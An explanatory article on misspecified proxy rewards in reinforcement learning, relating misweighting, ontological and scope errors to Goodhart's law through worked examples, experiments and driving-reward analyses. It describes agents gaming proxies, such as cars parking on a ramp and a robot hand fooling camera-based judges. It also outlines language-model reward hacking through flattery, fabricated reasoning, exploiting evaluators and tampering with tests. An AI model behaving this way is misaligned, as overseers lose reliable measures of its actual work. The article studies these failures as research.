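# Misweighting, ontological and scope errors in proxy rewards, and how they relate to Goodhart's law

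## Reward functions, proxies and the four Goodhart mechanisms

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. A reward function assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. Designers therefore have to turn what they want into a formula. For most real tasks nobody knows how to do that exactly, so they write a stand-in by hand or fit one to human feedback. This stand-in is called the proxy reward, and the function that would express exactly what they want is called the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that in practice it is often better to treat the reward function as a proxy for the objective than as its definition.

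A proxy reward may measure the right things but give them the wrong relative importance (misweighting), use the wrong measurements for the right concept (an ontological error), or measure the right thing over too narrow a range of situations (a scope error). Goodhart's law concerns what happens when an agent optimizes such a faulty proxy. It began as an economist's remark about targets, and later writers split it into four mechanisms. Connecting these errors to the mechanisms requires some notation for rewards and behaviour.

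### Markov decision processes and visit counts

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. The model also has a distribution over starting states and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Finally, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value.

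A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In each state, a deterministic policy always picks the same action, while a stochastic policy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run. Returns vary by chance from run to run, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, or value, J.

There is a second way to compute the value, and much of the theory of wrong proxies rests on it. For each pair of a state and an action, add up how often the policy is expected to produce that pair, with later occurrences discounted:

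F(s, a) = sum over steps t of γ^t × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call these numbers visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues, like *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use the term occupancy measure for the same thing. Now take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum over all pairs of R(s, a) times the probability of that pair at that step. Multiply by γ^t, add up over all steps, and group the terms by pair. R(s, a) stays the same from step to step, so it comes out of the sum over time, and what remains beside it is the visit count:

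J = sum over all pairs of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

This is an inner product of two lists of numbers, and it works like a shop bill. The visit counts are quantities and the rewards are prices. The environment and the policy settle the quantities, whatever the prices are, so one can price the same behaviour once under the true reward and once under the proxy. (A reward that also depends on the next state fits the formula too, once one averages it over the possible next states.)

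A robot starts on a lawn, and its future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step. It can mow, wait, or leave for the shed, where it rests forever. The true reward gives 1 for each step of mowing, 0.5 for each step of rest, because resting spares the battery, and 0 for waiting or leaving. A careless designer writes a proxy that gives 1.5 for each step of rest and otherwise matches the true reward.

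| Policy | Mow | Wait | Leave | Rest | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mow | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Toss a coin each step: mow or leave | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 5 | 13.18 |

Every row of visit counts adds up to 10, the total discounted time, 1/(1 − γ). The coin-tossing policy's visit counts are exactly one eleventh of the "always mow" row plus ten elevenths of the "leave at once" row, so its value under any reward function is the same weighted average of those two policies' values.

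That is a small case of a general result that Karwowski and colleagues use. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every corner of it corresponds to a deterministic policy. Value is linear on this solid, so some corner always attains the maximum. Optimal behaviour can therefore jump after a small change in reward. If the proxy gave a reward of 1.0 for rest, it would still be wrong, but mowing would still score higher, 10 to 9. The two options tie when the reward for rest is 10/9, or about 1.11. Just above that, the best policy switches from mowing forever to never mowing at all.

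Designers seldom set a price for every state and action separately. They choose a few measurable quantities, called features, and add them up with weights:

R(s, a) = w₁ × feature₁(s, a) + w₂ × feature₂(s, a) + …

For a self-driving car, the features might be commute time and acceleration. The value of a policy is then the sum of each feature's expected discounted total multiplied by its weight. Skalse and colleagues give a small example in which a household robot earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, so it earns 4 if it cleans the attic and the kitchen. Any reward function on a finite problem can be written as a weighted sum of features, because "took action a in state s" can itself serve as a feature. Knowing that a reward function has this form therefore tells us little about it unless we also know which features the designer picked and what weights they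 carry.

### The 1975 law

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark that became Goodhart's law in a paper on monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, lists it as the first reference to the law. The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) still use that wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*.

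*Goodhart's law* (2018) is an unsigned first-person account on a central-banking blog, evidently narrated by Goodhart. It traces the law to the early 1970s, when central banks wanted an intermediate target to help them control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures chosen as targets. The narrator describes the law as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

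The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its better-known form in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Goodhart's own wording is more useful here because it is about a relationship between two quantities. In reinforcement learning, these are a policy's value under the proxy and its value under the true reward.

### Four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that Goodhart's law covers at least four different phenomena. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made the definitions more formal in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so permits only those states of the world in which M exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally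 discussed.

**Regressional Goodhart.** Selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The model is one line:

M = G + noise

A very high reading of M usually comes partly from a high G and partly from noise that happened to raise the reading. If M is the sum of G and the noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then the expected goal is half the reading, so a candidate who scores 4 is worth 2 on average. If the variance of the noise is 3 instead, the same candidate is worth 1 on average. Garrabrant's example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height does help, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties is probably a worse player than the best player, who he says is six foot three.

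Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is also the mildest of the four, and "collapse" seems to me too strong a word for the normal case, in which the candidate with the highest M is still the best choice in expectation but has a lower goal value than M suggests. Whether this holds depends on the shape of the noise. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider a goal with variance 1 and a proxy equal to the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A candidate with a proxy value of 10.2 almost certainly has a goal value of 0.2, while one with a proxy value of −8.5 almost certainly has a goal value of 1.5. Picking the highest proxy value therefore selects the worse candidate, which a Bayesian estimate avoids by accounting for what is known about the noise.

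**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches states where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Garrabrant illustrates this with a proxy and a goal that are correlated and normally distributed, but restricted to points inside a large ball around the centre. If we draw some points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, drawing more points at first improves both the proxy and the goal, because they are correlated. With enough draws, however, the boundary limits the proxy, and the selected point lies close to the ball's outermost point in the proxy's direction, where the goal value is only average.

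Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In *model insufficiency*, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the designer has only an approximation that is good in the region the data came from. Suppose the goal is x − x²/10 and all the observations have x between 0 and 1. The proxy M = x is off by at most 0.1 in that range, so few people would include the squared term. As x increases, the goal peaks at 2.5 when x is 5, then falls back to zero when x is 10, where the proxy is 10.

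In a *change of regime*, a different relationship between the proxy and the goal applies beyond some boundary, so even a correct model of the observed region fails there. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal as M plus one term up to a cut-off and M plus another term above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so readings at the top of the scale go with more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would predict. A more exact model of the observed region can in principle correct the first form, but not this one.

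**Causal Goodhart.** Changing the proxy fails to change the goal because the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Garrabrant's test is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases with a high proxy value instead of producing them. Someone who picks days when many people carry umbrellas will find rainy days.

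**Adversarial Goodhart.** Another agent with a goal of its own exploits the proxy. Hennessy and Goodhart model people who will be scored by a published formula, as in consumer credit, and who can shift their inputs at a cost. If a shift of size a costs c × a²/2 and the formula gives that input a weight β, the best shift is β/c, and it raises the score by β²/c. With a weight of 2 and c = 4, each person shifts the input by one half and gains one point, although their true prospects have not changed. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind the original law.

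The four mechanisms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, as optimization increases, the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They offer this as a rough rule and report no measurements for it.

### Errors before training, mechanisms during it

An error type is a property of the proxy that exists before any training starts. Comparing the lawn robot's two reward functions shows that the proxy assigns 1.5 to rest when it should assign 0.5. A Goodhart mechanism is a way in which the proxy and the goal diverge while something optimizes the proxy. Identifying the mechanism requires knowing how the environment responds, which policies the search passes through and how strongly it optimizes, and the two reward functions don't contain this information. Whether a given error tends to trigger a given mechanism is therefore an empirical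 question.

Existing definitions of reward hacking already divide along this line. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least two of the available policies in strictly opposite order. This is a property of the pair, given an environment and a set of policies, and it holds whether or not anyone trains an agent. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) instead defines reward hacking as a policy update that raises the proxy value and lowers the true value. The robot's proxy and true reward are hackable because they rank always mowing and leaving at once in opposite order. The error in the proxy stays the same throughout training, but whether an update counts as reward hacking depends on the policy the robot starts from. Moving from always mowing to leaving at once counts, because the proxy value rises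 from 10 to 13.5 while the true value drops from 10 to 4.5. Moving from always waiting to leaving at once doesn't count, because the proxy value rises from 0 to 13.5 and the true value rises from 0 to 4.5, which leaves the designer better off.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimizing a wrong proxy makes the true reward rise and then fall. They generated small artificial environments (grids, trees and random transition tables), drew random pairs of reward functions, and blended each pair in varying proportions to get proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. This rise and fall happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points. The other proxies could still be poor, because the true reward can level off far below its maximum without ever falling.

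## The three-way classification and its nine test proxies

Karwowski and colleagues drew their reward functions at random, so their results don't show which mistakes designers make or which of those mistakes do damage. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead wrote nine wrong rewards by hand and sorted them into misweightings, ontological errors and scope errors. They trained agents on each one, then scored those agents with the true reward.

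### The definitions

Pan and colleagues explain each type with road traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and less acceleration by cars, because acceleration raises carbon emissions. A proxy that counts both but gives acceleration too little weight is a misweighting. It contains the same desiderata (things the designer wants) as the true reward and differs only in their relative importance.

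An ontological error occurs when the proxy and the true reward use different desiderata to capture the same concept. For example, average commute time and average velocity both measure congestion, so a planner who cares about commute time but rewards velocity has made an ontological error.

In a scope error, the proxy measures the desired outcomes only over a restricted domain, such as a limited area or period. A city that can't afford to monitor traffic speed on every road might monitor only its highways, and a system that optimizes highway speed can push congestion onto local streets.

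To apply any of these definitions, someone has to write down the true reward. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter chooses the true reward, but rarely possible for a real system.

### Four simulators and nine proxies

In the traffic simulator, the agent drives some of the cars and the rest follow a model of human driving. Pan and colleagues used two road layouts: a merge, where an on-ramp joins a highway, and a bottleneck, where the road loses lanes. In the COVID simulator, the agent is a policymaker who tightens or loosens social distancing rules for an artificial population. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. Riverraid is an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes.

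In the table below, "misaligned" means that the true reward dropped as the agents became more capable, and "phase transition" means that it dropped suddenly.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Misaligned? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (merge) | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic (bottleneck) | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
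| Traffic (merge) | Rewards velocity in place of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic (merge) | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
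| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

By type, one of the four misweightings led to misalignment, as did three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error.

The eight misweightings and ontological errors are far too few to show that misweightings are mostly safe and ontological errors mostly aren't. Suppose the type of error made no difference and four of the eight would cause trouble. There are 70 ways to pick which four, and in 17 of them three or more are ontological errors. Chance alone would therefore produce a contrast at least this strong in that direction about 24% of the time.

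Adding more cases of the same sort wouldn't help much, because Pan and colleagues constructed their proxies rather than sampling them from the reward functions people use. How much harm a misweighting does depends on how far off the weight is. The lawn robot's misweighting was harmless with a reward of 1.0 for rest and harmful with 1.5. A researcher could get almost any failure rate for misweightings by choosing milder or more severe examples. The nine cases do show that a misweighting can cause misalignment and that an ontological error can be harmless.

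### What happened as the agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues studied how well each proxy works as the agent gets better at optimizing it. They define optimization power as the set of policies the agent can effectively search, and they increased it mainly by enlarging the agent's two neural networks, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Changing the networks' width and depth varied the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. Overall, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

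As robustness checks, Pan and colleagues also varied three other capabilities, each in a single environment.

- In Riverraid they varied the number of training steps. Both rewards rose together at first, and after that the proxy reward rose at the expense of the true reward.
- In traffic they varied how finely the agent could control its cars, by rounding each action to the nearest multiple of some number ε. With a smaller ε the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
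- In the COVID simulator they varied how much of the population gets a random test, which determines how well the agent can see the epidemic. With more testing the proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

The traffic and COVID checks provide weaker support than the Riverraid check. If finer control or better information had helped the agents exploit the proxy, the proxy reward should have gone up, but it didn't. The agents may instead have settled on other policies that scored about as well on the proxy and happened to score worse on the true reward.

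The more striking results are the phase transitions, in which the proxy reward jumps and the true reward plunges at a certain network size because the agent starts behaving in a qualitatively different way. With the velocity proxy in the merge layout, small networks learned to bring their cars onto the highway while slowing the other traffic a little. Larger networks parked their cars on the ramp. Average velocity rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to make room for merging cars. But the average commute became much longer because the cars on the ramp didn't move.

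Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the small networks alone would have missed this. The lawn robot's jump came from a change in the reward, but here the reward stays fixed and a larger network finds a policy that the smaller ones had not.

With the COVID proxy that omits political cost, the larger network imposed strict distancing rules sooner than the smaller one. Acting early kept both intensive care bed use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored very well on the proxy. But it also meant harsh rules when the public could see little sign of an epidemic, which the true reward penalizes as a political cost. It is highly debatable whether a real government should prefer the smaller network's policy.

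The glucose result raises the same doubt more strongly. The proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, meaning hospital visits plus insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency room visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and the larger network's treatment cost more. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger network must have used more than that many extra units for every visit it prevented.

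Calling this misalignment depends on accepting the bill as the goal. Pan and colleagues take the point of view of a less well-off patient who would choose the cheapest plan, and they cite research on people in the United States who use too little insulin because of its price. A patient whose insurer pays would prefer the larger network's policy. The experiment shows that optimizing for lower health risk can raise cost, but it can't show which of the two is the wrong goal.

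### Positive correlation did not prevent the harm

Pan and colleagues checked whether these proxies were just bad ones, with hardly any relation to the true reward. They took two snapshots of an agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from when it earned its highest proxy reward. They ran each 30 times and computed the correlation between the proxy and true rewards across the runs. Of the four cases they report in the main text, only the velocity proxy in the merge layout had a negative correlation. Correlations were lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but still high.

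The strength of the correlation mattered to some extent. The acceleration proxy correlated highly with its true reward and caused no reward hacking, and hacking was worst where the correlation was negative. But the lane-change proxy in the bottleneck correlated positively with the true reward and still led to reward hacking.

This is possible because each correlation compares runs of one policy. Suppose three runs of a small network score 10, 11 and 12 on the proxy and 5, 6 and 7 on the true reward, while three runs of a large network score 20, 21 and 22 on the proxy and 1, 2 and 3 on the true reward. The correlation is perfect within each network, but moving from the small network to the large one raises the average proxy reward by 10 and lowers the average true reward by 4. So a designer who checks that a proxy tracks the goal on the current agent's behaviour learns little about what a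 stronger optimizer will find.

### Two results that sit badly with the table

Pan and colleagues classify the Riverraid misweighting as harmless, but in their training-steps experiment, longer training on a Riverraid proxy that penalizes jerky movement too little lowered the true reward. This is probably because the table records the effect of larger networks, the only test run on all nine proxies. The two Riverraid experiments may also differ slightly, since the objective is to score points in the table and to survive in the training-steps experiment. A proxy that is safe for larger networks but not for longer training would still be a problem for a designer.

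The other discrepancy is in the detection benchmark, which Pan and colleagues call Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy, which humans have checked and found acceptable, and must identify the problematic policies in a collection of others. The baseline detectors compare each policy's action probabilities with the trusted policy's at intervals during a run, then summarize the differences by their mean or range. The last two columns show how often a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

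| Case | Policies | Problematic | Detector using the mean (Jensen-Shannon) | Detector using the range (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, ontological | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

The misweighting proxy for the merge task is the acceleration proxy, which supposedly caused no misalignment. Yet seven of its ten policies count as problematic, a far larger share than the seven of 23 for the velocity proxy, the standard example of a proxy going wrong.

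The labels may explain this. One of the three researchers labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones. "Problematic" therefore means that a policy had a low true reward compared with the others, which could also be true of a network too small to learn to drive well. The trusted policies are consistent with this explanation. The one for the acceleration proxy is a network with two hidden layers of 96 units each, and the one for the velocity proxy has a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues don't discuss this, so the explanation is a guess.

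If the Riverraid misweighting counts as harmful, two of the four misweightings are harmful. If the acceleration proxy also counts, the total is three of four, the same as for ontological errors, and the apparent difference between the types disappears.

Detector performance also seems to differ between misweightings and ontological errors. Detectors based on the mean did well on both misweightings but little better than chance, or worse, on both ontological errors, while the range detector did best on the COVID case. This would make sense if ontological errors produced policies that behave normally most of the time and very differently at a few moments. But seven problematic and three acceptable policies give only 21 pairs to rank, and the range detector's score of 81.0% means it ranked 17 of them correctly. Pan and colleagues conclude only that different detectors suit different tasks, and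 every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task.

### Doubtful assignments

Several of the nine proxies don't fit their labels well. The clearest case is the COVID proxy that ignores political cost, which is classed as an ontological error. It adds up infections and the severity of distancing, and the true reward adds up the same things plus a political term. The proxy puts nothing in place of the missing term, so it is hard to see how it uses "different desiderata to capture the same concept". It could equally be called a misweighting with a weight of zero. The COVID proxy that gives health too little weight is a misweighting, and presumably it would remain one if the weight were a tenth or a thousandth as large. Whether it should change type at zero depends on whether one counts the missing quantity among the proxy's features. Reclassifying the political-cost proxy as a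 misweighting would change the tally to two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors.

The Riverraid proxy with a shooting penalty is odd in a different way, because shooting less is not another measure of success in a game about shooting. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they call a pacifist run, and took the game's score as the true reward. The proxy was harmless only because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints, and planes that survive longer pass more of them. If the game gave no points for checkpoints, the same proxy might well have been the worst of the nine.

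In the one scope error, the proxy measures velocity near the merge, while the stated traffic objective concerns commute time and acceleration. Read literally, the proxy covers too small an area and also measures the wrong quantity. A proxy that measured velocity over the whole road was enough to cause misalignment in the same layout, so we can't use this case to isolate the effect of narrow scope.

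### Later use, and two newer ways of sorting

The 2022 experiments used small networks in simulators and did not involve language models. Later researchers have used the test cases more than the three types. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the velocity proxy and its blocked on-ramps as an opening example. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) mentions the three types in its review of earlier work but does not use them in its method.

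Following *Correlated Proxies*, they assume that the proxy and the true reward have a known correlation r on the states and actions that some reference policy visits. They then train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that meets this condition. The method therefore treats a misweighting and an ontological error the same way if they have the same r. A variant does assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, so a designer who uses it is in effect assuming that the list of features is complete and only the weights are in doubt.

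Two works from 2026 classify these failures differently. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI systems and divides reward hacking into two kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is insufficiently constrained, so the agent can get around the task through a bug or an omission. The division helps in choosing a fix, which is generally a new reward for the first kind and a bug fix or an explicit rule for the second.

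All nine of Pan and colleagues' proxies are flawed rewards by construction, but some of their agents also exploited a flaw in the simulator. In the pacifist version of Riverraid, these agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, which earns them a high reward for surviving without shooting. The three error types don't cover this exploit, which repairing the simulator would end. A reward for forward progress might also end it, however, and Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between reward flaws and environment flaws is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

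Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey large language models and related systems, and sort by what the model exploits. They distinguish four levels:

- At the feature level, the model inflates surface traits that go with high scores, such as length or flattery.
- At the representation level, it takes shortcuts that the score can't distinguish from real work, such as a made-up chain of reasoning that leads to a correct answer.
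- At the evaluator level, it plays on the weaknesses of whoever or whatever does the scoring, which is often another model.
- At the environment level, it interferes with the tests, logs or sensors from which the score comes.

This classification covers behaviour, so it applies only once there is an agent to observe. The same faulty reward could lead one model to flatter and another to rewrite tests. Wang and colleagues also expect models to move from exploiting surface traits towards tampering as they become more capable, a shift that could not be predicted by comparing two reward formulas.

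The three schemes classify one well-known case differently. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, based on the judgments of people watching it on a screen. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. Dharna and colleagues place this among the flawed rewards, while Wang and colleagues list camera-angle tricks at the environment level. By Pan and colleagues' definitions, it is arguably a scope error, because the judges saw the right thing from only one viewpoint. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

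## Wrong weights on the right features

Misweighting has the simplest formula of the three error types. If φ(s, a) is the list of features and w is the list of true weights, the true reward is the weighted sum w · φ(s, a). The proxy is w′ · φ(s, a), which has the same features but different weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank. With two features, the error is therefore in a single ratio.

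### Corners and thresholds

A policy's feature totals are linear in its visit counts, so the totals that policies can reach form another flat-sided solid, or a polygon if there are two features. Each corner again corresponds to at least one deterministic policy.

Policies of equal value lie on a line whose slope is set by the weights. Sliding this line across the polygon towards higher values finds the best policy at the last point the line touches, which is a corner, or a whole edge if there is a tie. Tilting the line slightly usually leaves it resting on the same corner, so a small weight error usually doesn't change the best policy. Tilting it further moves it to another corner, and behaviour changes abruptly.

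Suppose a driving agent can reach the following totals for speed and smoothness, and the true weights are 1 and 1.

| Policy | Speed | Smoothness | True value | Proxy value with smoothness weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 11.2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 14 | 11.6 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 11 | 7.8 |
| D (only a more capable agent finds it) | 15 | −5 | 10 | 12 |

If we leave D aside for now and keep the speed weight at 1, a smoothness weight of s gives A a score of 10 + 2s, B a score of 8 + 6s and C a score of 3 + 8s. B beats A when s is above 0.5 and beats C when s is below 2.5. The designer can therefore use anywhere from half to two and a half times the correct weight, and B will still score highest or tie. Just below 0.5, the agent switches to A.

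A more capable agent might also find D, which is very fast and very jerky. With a smoothness weight of 0.6, the weaker agent picks B and the stronger one picks D, which has the lowest true value of the four. Switching from B to D raises the proxy value by only 0.4 but lowers the true value by 4. With D available, B has the highest proxy value only when the smoothness weight is between 7/11 (about 0.64) and 2.5. This may be why the lane-change proxy in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* failed suddenly as the networks grew.

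Since D scores at least as well as B on the proxy, the loss of true value can't exceed the weight error times the difference in smoothness, which is 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. But a more capable agent can often reach more extreme totals, which raises this limit.

Thresholds also appear only when the corners of the reachable set are far apart. A large problem can have so many deterministic policies that the edge of the set is almost a smooth curve. If the edge were an arc of a circle with radius 10, any error in the smoothness weight would move the choice. A weight of 0.6 would move it from (7.07, 7.07) to (8.57, 5.14), but the true value would fall only from 14.14 to 13.72, or 3%. So a weight error is most dangerous when some distant policy, like D, scores nearly as well on the proxy as the one the designer wants.

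### What published driving rewards imply about crashes

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for errors in reward functions that researchers had used. It reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines 10 closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions. Four identify faults: the function includes guidance rewards that aren't guaranteed to be safe, ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on, tolerates more risk than people do, or has a loophole that trained agents exploit. The other four warn that the function may omit something that matters, count something twice, or be the product of trial and error, or that the publication may not describe the problem fully.

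For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those ranked the crash above staying parked. Six of the seven include a penalty for collisions, so their designers had considered crashes but given them too little weight.

The reward function published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is an extreme case. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0. Parking would score higher only if the collision penalty exceeded 501, but the actual penalty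 for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The weight may be this small because it was set for a different scale of damage, which would show that a weight can't be interpreted without its units.

Passing the ranking check isn't enough, because a reward function can prefer parking to a certain crash and still accept a very high risk of one. To measure this, Knox and colleagues use indifference points. Let p be the probability of a successful drive at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

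value(parked) = p × value(success) + (1 − p) × value(crash)

One of the two functions that pass the ranking check is for crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Sitting still until the 20-second limit scores −1, a 4-second crossing scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Driving and sitting still therefore have the same expected score when the probability of crossing safely is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better on average than sitting still as long as the car crashes less than once every 0.11 km.

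This tolerance depends on the time limit as well as the weights. The same researchers used a 60-second limit where the driver's view is blocked. If nothing else changed, sitting still would score −3, and fewer than two successful crossings per crash would be enough to justify driving.

The other function, from a system called LeTS-Drive, gives 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix prints a crash value of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Including that part gives about −2,342, the value that produces the published result.) Knox and colleagues estimate that a car with this collision rate crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine functions requires safer driving than that teenager's.

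The comparison is rough, because LeTS-Drive's routes are only 40 metres long and run through crowds, where a kilometre is harder to drive than on an ordinary road. But the gap is a factor of 2,000, so the conclusion would survive large corrections for these differences. By the same formula, CARLA's collision penalty would have to be about two million points for the function to require 2,000 km per crash.

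A large penalty may teach a poor driver never to move, which gives researchers a reason to keep it low. With the intersection numbers, a beginner who gets across 80% of the time has an expected score of −1.38, which is worse than sitting still. At 90%, the expected score is −0.29, and driving is better than sitting still. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at a level that people would accept on real roads, starting training with a smaller one, and raising it to the true level as the car improves.

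Another suggestion is to avoid weights altogether by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure helps with collisions, but someone still has to put a dollar value on sparing a passenger a fright when the car brakes late.

### What tuning has to observe

Wrong weights can remain after repeated tuning, even though a designer who sees the car crash can raise the collision penalty and train again. All eight of the research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted weights or features by hand until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. Five of their eight reward functions still rank a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked. Two don't, and the comparison couldn't be calculated for the eighth.

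Tuning can miss such an error because it tests only the behaviours that the agent learns. Under the CARLA reward, a successful drive scores 1,003 and a crash halfway scores 501, so an agent that can easily drive safely will do so, and the collision weight will look fine. The error matters once the agent can make more progress by taking more risk.

Tuning works only if somebody can observe the true value, or judge it reliably, for the policies that the final agent will choose among. In the speed and smoothness example, watching the weaker agent choose B shows only that the smoothness weight is between 0.5 and 2.5. Weights of 0.6 and 1 produce the same behaviour in that agent, so testing it can't tell them apart. Asking people whether they prefer B or D would rule out 0.6, but somebody has to think of D first. Indifference points also rely on asking people about imagined drives, so they don't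 require any training.

Tuning can also fit the weights to the learning algorithm instead of the task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 24 practitioners they surveyed had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then studied the practice in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

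A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The true reward gives 1 to the two combinations without hunger and 0 to the others, so every other reward function differs from it only in its weights. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the total time agents spent without hunger during training. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When they changed the algorithm, using 107 functions, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

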